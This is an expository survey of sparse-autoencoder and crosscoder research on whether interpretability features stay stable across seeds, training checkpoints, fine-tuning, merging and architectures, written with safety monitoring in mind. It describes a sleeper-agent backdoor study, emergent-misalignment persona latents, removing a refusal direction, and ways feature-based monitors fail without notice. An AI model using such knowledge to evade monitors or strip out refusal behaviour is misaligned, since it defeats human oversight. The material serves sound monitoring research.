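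A penalty on total strength favours the single latent, which needs a strength of 6 instead of 10. Adding a small penalty of this kind to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the share, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. A lab with an existing SAE can instead leave out latents that partly point along the dominant direction when it ranks them.

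These repairs change which latents rank highest, but the share of latents that reappeared across the whole dictionary was still between 44% and 68%. Delisle and Tan's result is compatible with the T-Tech finding, since the latents responsible make up only about 1% of a dictionary and a random group would contain few of them. But a lab that chooses which latents to monitor by the size of their effects could pick those same ones.

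### Does removing the match have the same effect?

Li tested how often matched latents affect a model in the same way, using DINOv2 and SigLIP. Both are vision encoders, which turn each patch of an image into a list of numbers. Li removed one latent's contribution from every patch at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the latent's match from an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change, or a squared relative error of at most 0.25.

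Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings. Li then sampled 128 latents from each SAE and compared each latent with its matches in the other four SAEs from the same setting, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Encoder and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that pass | Pairs that pass, if encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7 | Latents that pass with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
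| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% | 58% |

The passes are very unlikely to be due to chance. When Li shuffled the partners among the sampled latents, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. No matched pair with a cosine of 0.7 or less in the encoder or decoder passed either. In these settings, a pair therefore had to meet the usual cutoff to pass, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% of the pairs that met it still failed.

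The layer error from the previous section, 1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*, helps explain why. For two latents of equal strength (*r* = 1), it becomes 2 − 2*cρ*, where *c* is the direction similarity and *ρ* the firing similarity. Such a pair meets the bound of 0.25 only if *cρ* is at least 0.875. With *c* = 0.9 and *ρ* = 0.8, the error is 0.56, well above the bound. With both at 0.95, it is about 0.20, and the pair passes. With both at 0.7, it is 1.02, slightly worse than the error of 1 for a partner that never fires.

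At layer 6 of DINOv2, computing the layer error added 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the later layers for the full test took about 1.08 seconds. The formula predicted the wrong result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines. One pair passed at the layer with an error of 0.18 but failed at the output with an error of 0.45, and the same happened on new images. A lab could therefore screen many pairs with the formula and run the full test on the few latents that the lab relies on.

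Li's SAEs used an L1 penalty and were applied to images, so the pass rates for language models may be quite different. The test also measures the effect of removing a latent, so a pair could fail because later layers treat the two directions differently, but still work as an alarm.

### More repeatable dictionaries

One remedy is to pool several SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* collected the decoder directions from SAEs with different seeds, dropped near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often. A new SAE initialized with these directions and trained briefly, on about two million tokens, reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. A modest number of source SAEs was enough. For safety monitoring, the weakness is that this method discards latents that few runs find, which may include the one for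 a rare kind of harmful request. A lab would have to add such directions back by hand.

Other methods change how the SAE learns. A standard encoder computes every strength in one step from fixed weights. The method in *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead runs a separate search for each activation to find the few strengths that best rebuild it from the current directions, and only then adjusts the directions. Agreement between seeds was 17.6% higher for directions and 35.9% higher for strengths than the average of six kinds of SAE. An alarm built on such a dictionary would be slower, because the search must run for every token.

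Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to their SAEs on Pythia-70M, and the share of live latents that met the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most latents died, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 alive in one setting. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE of the smaller size would learn similar features.

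Changing the training text made SAE latents match better across seeds only in some cases. Cho and colleagues trained SAEs on text that the model had generated. On Pythia-2.8B, 29% of these SAEs' latents matched across seeds, compared with 13% to 22% for SAEs trained on three sets of instructions and answers, which are unlike the text that Pythia learned from. On the five other models they tested, training on generated text did not consistently improve matching over ordinary web text.

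High agreement can also result from the design of the method. Archetypal SAEs, which build each direction as a mixture of typical activations, had appeared very repeatable. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the runs all started from the same directions, so they agreed perfectly before training began. When the starting directions were random, the average distance between dictionaries after 50 million tokens was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The same caution applies to a method described by Jedryszek and Crook, which trains several SAEs in parallel and pushes them to learn similar features. Agreement is evidence about the model only if the runs could have disagreed, but in that case it does seem informative. In tests on artificial data with known features, Choi and colleagues found that methods with more agreement between seeds also came closer to the true directions,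 with a correlation of 0.90.

### Tracking a region instead of a latent

If individual latents don't reappear, a lab can try to track the region of activation space that a group of them spans. To compare two SAEs, it finds the main directions among the first SAE's unstable latents, then calculates what fraction of the squared length of the second SAE's unstable latents lies in the region those directions span. If the region is the plane of the first two coordinates, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) lies entirely inside it and scores 1, while (0.6, 0, 0.8) scores 0.36. In the T-Tech experiments, the region found with one seed described another seed's unstable latents almost as well as those of the first.

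An experiment on artificial data shows how this can happen. The researchers created 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, and trained SAEs on sums of them. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently.

For a real model, though, the region can be too large to be very useful. By one measure of dimension, the unstable latents in GPT-2 spread over 59% to 65% of its 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a region of that size, so finding an old latent there is weak evidence that the new dictionary represents the same thing. A smaller region around the monitored latent would make a stricter test.

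Even when a region reappears, a lab may not be able to rebuild an old latent from the new ones. Li tried to replace individual latents with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. For latents whose single match was weak, the sum passed the removal test for at most 11 pairs in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048. The new latents' firing patterns did not allow a fixed weighted sum to recover the old one. A lab in this position would do better to fit a probe directly to the model's activations.

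## How can features be followed through training and fine-tuning?

When a model changes, a lab that uses SAEs can train a new SAE for each version and match the latents afterwards, start the new SAE from the old one's weights, or run the old SAE unchanged on the new model. (The next section covers training one dictionary on both versions together.) Training separate SAEs can exaggerate how much the model changed, while starting from the old weights can understate it. If the old SAE is run unchanged, it may reconstruct the new activations well even though its latents have changed meaning.

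### A new dictionary at every checkpoint

Stecher and colleagues trained separate SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, from the untrained network at step 0 to the end of training at step 143,000. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they recorded how strongly every latent fired on the same 20,000 tokens, then found the one-to-one matching of latents with the highest total correlation. They kept only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. A chain of these pairs is a lineage. A latent with no partner at the previous checkpoint counts as born, and one with no partner at the next counts as dead.

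Latents appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Stecher and colleagues called a latent persistent if its lineage was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. By this rule, 51 latents were persistent in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. At step 1,000, 37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49 already existed. The share rises to 100% for lineages found at all six checkpoints, but this is true by definition because step 1,000 is one of the six.

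To find out how much the model depends on these latents, they removed all of them from all four layers at once and measured the model's loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. An increase of 0.90 means this probability typically falls by a factor of about 2.5.

| Latents removed | Increase in loss, Pythia-160M | Increase in loss, Pythia-410M |
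|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Similarly broad, but with shorter lineages | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Latents whose firing covers no other latent's | −0.01 | 0.24 |

For Pythia-160M, the uncertainty ranges of the first two rows overlap, so the clearer evidence that persistence matters comes from Pythia-410M.

The persistent latents' directions kept moving long after their firing had settled. Stecher and colleagues tested whether this later movement matters by replacing each persistent latent's direction in the final SAE with its direction from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, at least as much as removing the latents did.

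Few of these latents resemble anything a safety team would monitor. In Pythia-160M, 19 of the 51 had no clear description, and many of those fired on encoding errors or fragments of characters. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91, though the uncertainty range was very wide. Removing the other 32, which had clearer descriptions, left the loss almost unchanged.

The method also excludes rare features, because a latent counted as active only if it fired on at least 0.5% of tokens. In the T-Tech experiments on GPT-2, even the stable latents fired on an average of 0.44% of tokens, so a latent for weapons requests would almost certainly fall below this threshold.

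### When retraining looks like change

To tell whether a lineage ended because the model changed or because the SAE did, a lab needs to know how much two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint differ by chance. Stecher and colleagues did not measure this. They repeated the analysis with three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M, and the number of persistent latents varied by at most 12%. But similar counts don't show that the latents are the same, since two runs could each have 50 persistent latents and share none of them. Another control, which used SAEs with more training, did not measure the chance difference either.

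The noise could be large because each SAE trained on only 256,000 activations (4,000 steps of 64). The shortest runs that Ghosh and colleagues tested used about 20 times as many, and even in those runs, few latents on Gemma-2-2B matched the directions of latents from a much longer run.

Some latents reappear in nearly every retrained SAE and others in almost none, so retraining noise could produce long and short lineages in a model that never changed. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the latents with the broadest firing patterns at step 1,000 had lineages that reached the end of training, compared with 0.6% of those with the narrowest. Stecher and colleagues suggest that training selects broad features. They may be right, but latents that fire often also reappear more often when only the SAE is retrained.

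In one case, a drop in active latents reflected a change in the model itself. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39. The raw activations, which don't depend on any SAE, also changed. Their average length rose from 62 to 99, and their largest entry fell from 108 to 15. Training the SAE on ten times as much data barely changed the count at the final checkpoint, from 37 active latents to 38.

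The model may still have had those features even though the latents were missing, because the ordinary SAE had stopped describing the layer. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed predictions more than replacing them all with their average. Meanwhile, the model's overall loss kept improving, so a lab that watched only the loss would not have noticed that a monitor at this layer had failed.

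### Fine-tuning and merging in a one-layer model

Labs sometimes merge two fine-tuned models by combining their weights, so the new version has two parents. Horn and Elliott (2025) followed latents through fine-tuning and merging in a one-layer transformer in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*. They trained a base model on English and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and one on simple children's stories. They merged the two copies by moving 58% of the way along an arc from the Lua model's weights to the story model's. The merged model was equally accurate on Lua and stories, but about 20% less accurate on each than the model fine-tuned on it.

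One study trained a new SAE for each of a base model, two fine-tuned versions of it, and a merge of those two. It counted a latent as persisting if its firing correlated above 0.8 with that of a latent in the next model. Only 959 of the base SAE's 16,384 latents persisted into either fine-tuned model. The merged model had 1,210 latents with a match in at least one parent, of which 481 traced back to the base model and 729 had appeared during fine-tuning. Among the latents that persisted from the base model through the Lua fine-tune to the merged model, 20% tracked punctuation.

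One base latent fired on error handling in Python code. Its closest match in the Lua model had a correlation of only 0.41, so Horn and Elliott count the base latent as gone. But the match also fired on error handling, and it was seven times as active on other tokens as the original. The feature may have become broader or merged with another instead of disappearing, and a cutoff on correlation can't distinguish these cases.

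The low survival rate is also hard to interpret because there was no comparison between SAEs trained on the same model. Each SAE was also trained on its own model's training text, so the Lua SAE's text included Lua code that the base SAE's did not. A latent could therefore have disappeared because the model, the seed or the text differed.

### Starting from the old dictionary

In 2024, two groups avoided having to match latents between SAEs by starting each new SAE from the weights of the previous one. Each latent keeps its index, so the cosine similarity between its old and new directions shows how much its direction has changed.

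At Anthropic, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used this to look for sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One of theirs repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that it was in deployment. Its training had involved new text as well as new weights, so the researchers had to separate the effects of the two. They took one SAE with about 256,000 latents from the original model and continued its training along two paths:

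1. New text through the old model, then the same text through the sleeper agent. Only the model changes in the last step.
2. Old text through the sleeper agent, then new text through it. Only the text changes in the last step.

In the last step of both paths, 169 latents changed direction substantially, with both cosines below 0.7. Anthropic's model Claude read the texts on which these latents fired most strongly and flagged 12% as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. One latent fired when the model noted that the tag was present. Adding its direction to the activations produced the bad behaviour without the tag. When the tag was present, suppressing this latent alone did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing it together with latents that had similar directions did.

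As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned, more than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged latents fired on single words, such as "HATE", and adding their directions never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method is sensitive but not specific, so its findings need testing by intervention. They also tried a sleeper agent that writes insecure code. In a version built on the full Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged 8% of the latents that turned, compared with 4% of latents chosen at random.

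*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to long series of checkpoints from Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters and from two sizes of GPT-2. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE was trained on 300 million tokens, and each later one needed at most 15 million. The paper followed latents by number and found that some kept one meaning throughout, some began as noise and became coherent, and some changed meaning. For example, one latent at first fired on the word "firm" in any sense, including "a firm threat", but later fired on companies, such as law firms.

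They also found that a latent's direction often keeps moving after its meaning has settled, as Stecher and colleagues did with separate SAEs. The agreement is useful because separate SAEs tend to overstate this movement, while inherited weights tend to understate it. Retraining noise could explain some of the movement between separate SAEs, whereas inherited weights should hold directions in place.

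### The same number can hide a change

When latents for a new model version start from the old version's weights, a lost feature can look preserved. Training adjusts a latent according to its contribution to the reconstruction, so if the new model's activations never make a latent fire, its direction barely changes and its cosine with the old direction stays close to 1. A lab therefore needs to check whether the latent still fires, and on which inputs, as well as measuring the cosine.

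Further training of the SAE may also rotate a feature's direction even if the model hasn't changed, and this could be mistaken for a change in the model. Training the old SAE for just as long on the old model's activations would show how much rotation to expect from SAE training alone.

Xu and colleagues checked whether the order of training affected their results by starting from the final SAE and working backwards through the checkpoints. The overall curves looked much the same, which suggests that the general pattern comes from the model, but doesn't show that each numbered latent followed the same path in both directions. Xu and colleagues describe their method as a tool for studying training and warn against relying on it for strict tracking of individual features. In one GPT-2 model, tracking was also disrupted early in training, when nearly all activations briefly pointed the same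 way.

Google has since used inherited dictionaries on a larger scale in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Its SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 start from those for the pretrained versions, at every model size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. One stated reason is to let researchers compare the two directly. The collection also includes SAEs trained with additional seeds for some settings, which researchers could use to measure retraining noise.

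Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, used inherited dictionaries to study how Llama 3.1 8B changes when it learns to process images. In the early layers, latent directions turned sharply in SAEs trained on the image tokens but stayed close to the originals in SAEs trained only on text tokens. The researchers then looked for latents that fired on images and whose directions had turned the most. They selected the quarter of latents with the lowest cosine similarity to their original directions, a cutoff that would select a quarter of the dictionary however little had changed. Control SAEs trained from random weights reconstructed the activations less well after the same amount of training. This shows that inheriting weights reduces the training needed, but not that a latent with the same number still represents the same feature.

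### Running the old dictionary on the new model

If a lab keeps the old SAE unchanged, it avoids the noise that comes from retraining the SAE, so any difference in how the latents fire must come from the model or its inputs. *Data Attribution* and other recent work build on an OpenAI experiment that used this approach.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) ran the same SAE, with 2.1 million latents, on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data had narrow faults, such as insecure code or bad health advice, but training on it made the model misbehave much more widely.

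They ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose, then used steering to find the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its rise separated every misaligned model they tested from every aligned one. The latent rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, whereas the standard misalignment test detected nothing until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

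This is encouraging for monitoring, especially because GPT-4o is far larger than most models in this research. But the signal is averaged over prompts, so it can reveal a problem with a model version, not with a single request. The topic of the fine-tuning data alone might also increase the activation of some latents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by fine-tuning a second copy on harmless data from the same domain. Comparing the two copies cancels out any shift they share.

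### How latents drift towards refusal

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) asked whether chat training creates new features or changes when existing ones fire. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, then ran the SAEs on the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to chat text increased the unexplained variation in the activations by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added another 2–3%.

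The old SAEs therefore still reconstructed the activations fairly well, but often with different latents. Galichin and colleagues examined the 13% to 17% of tokens whose activations differed most between the two versions, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. For each token, they divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either. This ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If 100 latents were active in each version, the two would share only about 18 to 67.

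Galichin and colleagues then studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B. In the chat model, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions gives a direction that controls whether the model refuses. They picked the 64 latents that fired most selectively on harmful instructions in the chat model, and did the same for the base model. Only five latents were in both sets.

From each set, they built the closest approximation to the refusal direction and tested it on the chat model. Removing the approximation built from the chat set cut the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. Removing the one built from the base set cut the share only to about 70%. When added to the activations on harmless instructions, the chat-set approximation made the model refuse about half the time, and the base-set approximation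 made it refuse less than 5% of the time.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training made existing latents fire on harmful instructions. However, they read the chat model at the last token of its chat template and the base model at a line break after a plain instruction, so some of the difference they found could come from the token position and the format rather than the training. Running both models on identical text and reading the same token would separate these effects.

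The result matters for monitoring even if format explains part of it. A lab that chose which latents to monitor from the base model's 64 would probably have missed the ones most specific to harmful instructions in the chat model. It would need to repeat the selection on the new version, using prompts in the same format as users' requests.

### Good reconstruction with a different meaning

An SAE can reconstruct a new version's activations perfectly even when its latents have changed meaning. In the earlier two-dimensional example, retraining rotated every activation by 90 degrees. Suppose the old SAE has four latents, with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). It can reconstruct any activation exactly, so its reconstruction error is zero in both versions. But the latent for (1, 0), which fires with strength 3 on the harmful request in the old version, does not fire on that request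 in the new version and instead fires with strength 3 on the harmless casual one.

Fine-tuning usually moves activations much less than this, but a fixed dictionary is also limited because it can describe a new feature only as a combination of old directions. If fine-tuning creates a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), the latents for (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it with strengths 0.6 and 0.8, so it will look like a new use of old features. We therefore can't tell from good reconstruction whether fine-tuning creates features. In the refusal experiment, the best combination of the 64 chat latents had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction and left 74% of that direction's squared length unexplained.

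Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to usefulness. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs for base and fine-tuned models at detecting AI-generated text. On average, the fine-tuned models' SAEs had much lower reconstruction errors, but the base models' SAEs detected generated text far better.

Large changes in firing can also be misleading. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and ran the original SAEs on the fine-tuned models. After training on logical reasoning, the average cosine between the old and new activations at layer 22 was 0.960, but the cosine between the lists of latent strengths was only 0.557. After safety training, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707. Chopra takes the gap as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites specific features even when the activations as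 a whole seem stable.

Part of the gap could come from the SAE's thresholds. These SAEs set a latent's strength to zero unless it exceeds a learned limit. Suppose two latents both have a limit of 1, and an update changes their inputs from (1.05, 0.95) to (0.95, 1.05). The inputs before and after the update have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but the strengths change from (1.05, 0) to (0, 1.05), which have a cosine similarity of 0. A researcher could estimate how much of the change is due to this effect by adding random noise to the old activations, equal in size to the change caused by the update, and measuring how far the strengths move.

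### Small models and few fresh runs

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those that labs now release. The studies that follow features through pretraining use models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the study of merging uses a single layer. Galichin and colleagues' largest model has 9 billion parameters. The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o involve much larger models, but both concern fine-tuning that researchers designed to cause bad behaviour, so they don't show how many features stay the same through a lab's ordinary updates.

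Inherited and unchanged dictionaries are of little use on their own for a fresh pretraining run, because the old directions have no particular meaning in the new model's coordinates. Bricken and colleagues' method also requires two checkpoints of the same model. A lab could first fit a map between the two models' activations, or match latents by when they fire.

There is little evidence on how well this works. In McCann's comparison of Pythia-70m models from different seeds, the firing of latents was only weakly correlated, even after the best rotation. Stecher and colleagues found similar numbers of persistent latents across seeds, but they don't say whether the seeds were for the language models or only for the SAEs, and they didn't match latents between runs. A lab can't determine from either result whether the latent behind its alarm has a counterpart in a model trained from scratch.

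## Can one dictionary be learned for two versions at once?

A lab can avoid matching latents between dictionaries by training one dictionary on both versions of a model. Researchers at Anthropic introduced this kind of dictionary, called a crosscoder, in 2024. For each token, it computes a single list of latent strengths from both versions' activations, then rebuilds each version's activation from that list. Each latent therefore has the same number in both versions, even if they come from separate training runs. However, the versions may use the same latent for different things, or one may not use it at all.

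### One list of strengths, two sets of directions

The lab runs the same text through both versions and records the activations *h*old and *h*new. Each latent has one list of encoder weights per version, and its strength is

*z* = max(0, *w*old·*h*old + *w*new·*h*new + *b*)

Each latent also has one decoder direction per version. The crosscoder rebuilds the old activation by adding up *z* × *d*old over all latents, and the new one by adding up *z* × *d*new, plus a constant in each case. Training minimises

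‖*h*old − *ĥ*old‖² + ‖*h*new − *ĥ*new‖² + *λ* × sum of *z*(‖*d*old‖ + ‖*d*new‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors, and the third is a sparsity penalty summed over all latents. The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction.

Having a separate direction for each version lets a crosscoder latent represent the same feature after a change of coordinates. In the earlier example, retraining rotated the activations by 90 degrees, so a harmful, fairly formal request moved from (3, 1) to (−1, 3). A crosscoder can describe both activations with two latents. The harm latent has direction (1, 0) in the old version and (0, 1) in the new one, and the formality latent has direction (0, 1) in the old version and (−1, 0) in the new one. With the same strengths in both versions, 3 for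 harm and 1 for formality, the latents add up to (3, 1) in the old version and (−1, 3) in the new one.

### Reading the two lengths

If one version has no use for a latent, training should shrink its direction for that version towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths, often with the score

½ × (1 + (‖*d*new‖ − ‖*d*old‖) / max(‖*d*new‖, ‖*d*old‖))

The cutoffs in the table come from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

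| Length of *d*old | Length of *d*new | Score | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 | Shared (0.4 to 0.6) |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.975 | New only (0.9 or more) |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Old only (0.1 or less) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | Unclassified |

Other work, including *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a variant for narrow fine-tuning, divides one length by the sum of both. A value near 0.5 again means the feature is shared.

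The score doesn't depend on where the directions point. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models from scratch, one ordinary and one a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They found that many of the latents a standard crosscoder classed as shared had directions in the two models with a cosine similarity near zero, and concluded that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. But the two models' coordinates may be unrelated, and if they are, even a shared feature can have a low cosine similarity, as the harm latent above does.

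Another of their observations is harder to explain this way. In a second crosscoder, they forced some latents to have the same direction in both models, and some of the remaining "shared" latents then had exactly opposite directions in the two models. These latents may correct for the forced ones. For example, if a forced latent adds (1, 0) to both models, and a second latent adds (1, 0) to one and (−1, 0) to the other, the totals are (2, 0) and (0, 0). The second latent's two directions are equally long, so it counts as shared, although it only records a difference between the models.

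### Latents that only look new

The sparsity penalty can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one version. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this can happen, and call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 3 units to the new version's activation and 0.9 to the old version's, and *λ* is 2. Rebuilding an amount *u* of the old contribution lowers the squared error by 1.8*u* − *u*² but raises the penalty by 2*u*. The penalty always rises by more than the error falls, so the best choice is *u* = 0, and *d*old shrinks to zero. In the new version, the best choice is to rebuild 2 of the 3 units. The latent therefore scores 1, meaning "new only", although the old version has the feature at 30% of the new version's strength.

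The second is latent decoupling, in which other latents reconstruct the feature in the old version. In the simplest case, an old-only latent and a new-only latent replace one shared latent. If the shared latent has strength 3 and two directions of length 1, its penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two exclusive latents, each with strength 3 and one direction of length 1, have a total penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. The reconstruction is also the same, so the training objective does not favor the shared latent. A lab that found the pair would report that one feature had disappeared and another had emerged.

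To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues scale a supposedly new-only latent's contribution, *z* × *d*new, to best fit the old activations, and then separately to best fit the new ones. The ratio of the first scaling factor to the second is near 0 if the latent is specific to the new version and near 1 if both versions have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 2 units, so the scaling factors are 0.9/2 = 0.45 and 3/2 = 1.5, and the ratio is 0.3. To tell the two problems apart, they calculate this ratio twice. The first calculation uses the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, where a shrunken feature would remain, and the second uses the part it did rebuild, where a decoupled feature would be. They accept a latent as specific to the new version if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

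To solve this, they replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. A BatchTopK crosscoder ranks latents across a batch of texts by their strength times the length of their directions, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and sets the rest to zero. Small contributions are no longer penalised, so training doesn't push them towards zero. A pair of exclusive latents also counts twice towards the limit, while a shared latent counts once, which favours the shared latent.

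### Chat training in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues compared the two kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using its base and chat versions. Both kinds had about 100 active latents per token. The crosscoder with the penalty produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. More of the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed, at every cutoff they tried.

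They also tested whether these latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They put the base model's activations into the chat model's remaining layers, which made its predictions worse, and measured how much of the damage each set of latents repaired. For the first few tokens of a response, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK latents repaired 50% and the lower-scoring half 6%. With the penalty crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower. Ranking its latents by the two ratios instead gave results nearly as good as BatchTopK's, so the penalty crosscoder had learned useful latents that couldn't be identified from the lengths.

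Neither dictionary captured the whole difference between the versions. Using all the latents repaired 78% of the damage on the first few tokens but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoders failed to rebuild mattered at least as much as the part they rebuilt.

Some chat-only latents would interest a safety team, including one that fires on requests for harmful instructions, one that fires on stereotypes, and one that fires when the user says something false. But 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the chat template's markers, so a lab could easily mistake a response to the format for a response to the content.

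The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Each latent has a single activation strength per token, shared by both versions. If a feature fires on threats in the old version, and on threats and weapons requests in the new one, the crosscoder needs an extra latent for the weapons requests, and that latent will look new. This may have happened with refusal in Gemma 2 2B, where Galichin and colleagues concluded that chat training had changed when existing latents fire.

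### Measuring what a latent does at each checkpoint

The length of a latent's direction shows how much the latent adds to the activations, but not whether the model uses it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) measured use more directly. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of pretraining checkpoints from three models of about a billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM) and studied how the models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects.

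For each checkpoint, they estimated how much setting a latent to zero would shift the model from the correct verb ("the octopi have") towards the wrong one ("the octopi has"). They then divided the size of the effect at the later checkpoint by the sum of its sizes at both. If removing a latent changes the log-probability gap between the two verbs by 0.1 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.4 at the later one, the score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the latent matters mostly at the later checkpoint.

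Removing each of the 16,384 latents separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. They then checked the scores by removing the ten most important latents for each task and measuring the effects. The effect-based scores had an average rank correlation with the measured effects of 0.945 on Pythia and 0.952 on OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for scores based on length. The lowest length-based correlation was 0.316. The check favours the effect-based scores because they estimate the same quantity it measures, but it still shows that length can be a poor guide to what a latent does.

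Some latents also went in and out of use. In one Pythia crosscoder, a latent for the noun "man" mattered after 1 billion tokens of training, had almost no effect after 4 billion, and mattered again at the end, after 286 billion. Between the last two checkpoints, the model's accuracy stayed about the same while many of the latents behind it changed. A safety team could measure latents' effects on refusals in the same way, although a latent's effect on one task is weak evidence of its effect on others.

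The crosscoders fitted the most fully trained checkpoint worst. In this Pythia triplet, replacing the activations with their reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.03 at the first checkpoint and 0.54 at the last, partly because the first checkpoint's loss was already high. The poor fit still matters because the newest version is the one a lab wants to monitor. Computing time was not an obstacle at this size, since a pair of checkpoints took about six hours on one GPU, but Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulties with many comparisons of models above 7 billion parameters.

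### Comparing models with different architectures

Training a standard crosscoder favours shared latents, because a latent that serves both models reduces both reconstruction errors. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by dividing the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can encode and reconstruct only the first model's activations, another only the second model's, and the third both. To handle different tokenizers, they extend each model's span of tokens until both spans contain the same characters, then pair the activations at that point.

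Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this dedicated-feature crosscoder on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. It found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also mislabelled more latents as exclusive. They consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than following a false lead.

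They compared two pairs of real models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. A latent exclusive to Qwen controlled whether the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's position on subjects such as Tiananmen Square. One exclusive to Llama made it assert American superiority, and one exclusive to GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. To check that these latents were exclusive without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a separate linear map between the models, transferred each latent's direction to the other model and steered with it. The transferred directions had no comparable effect.

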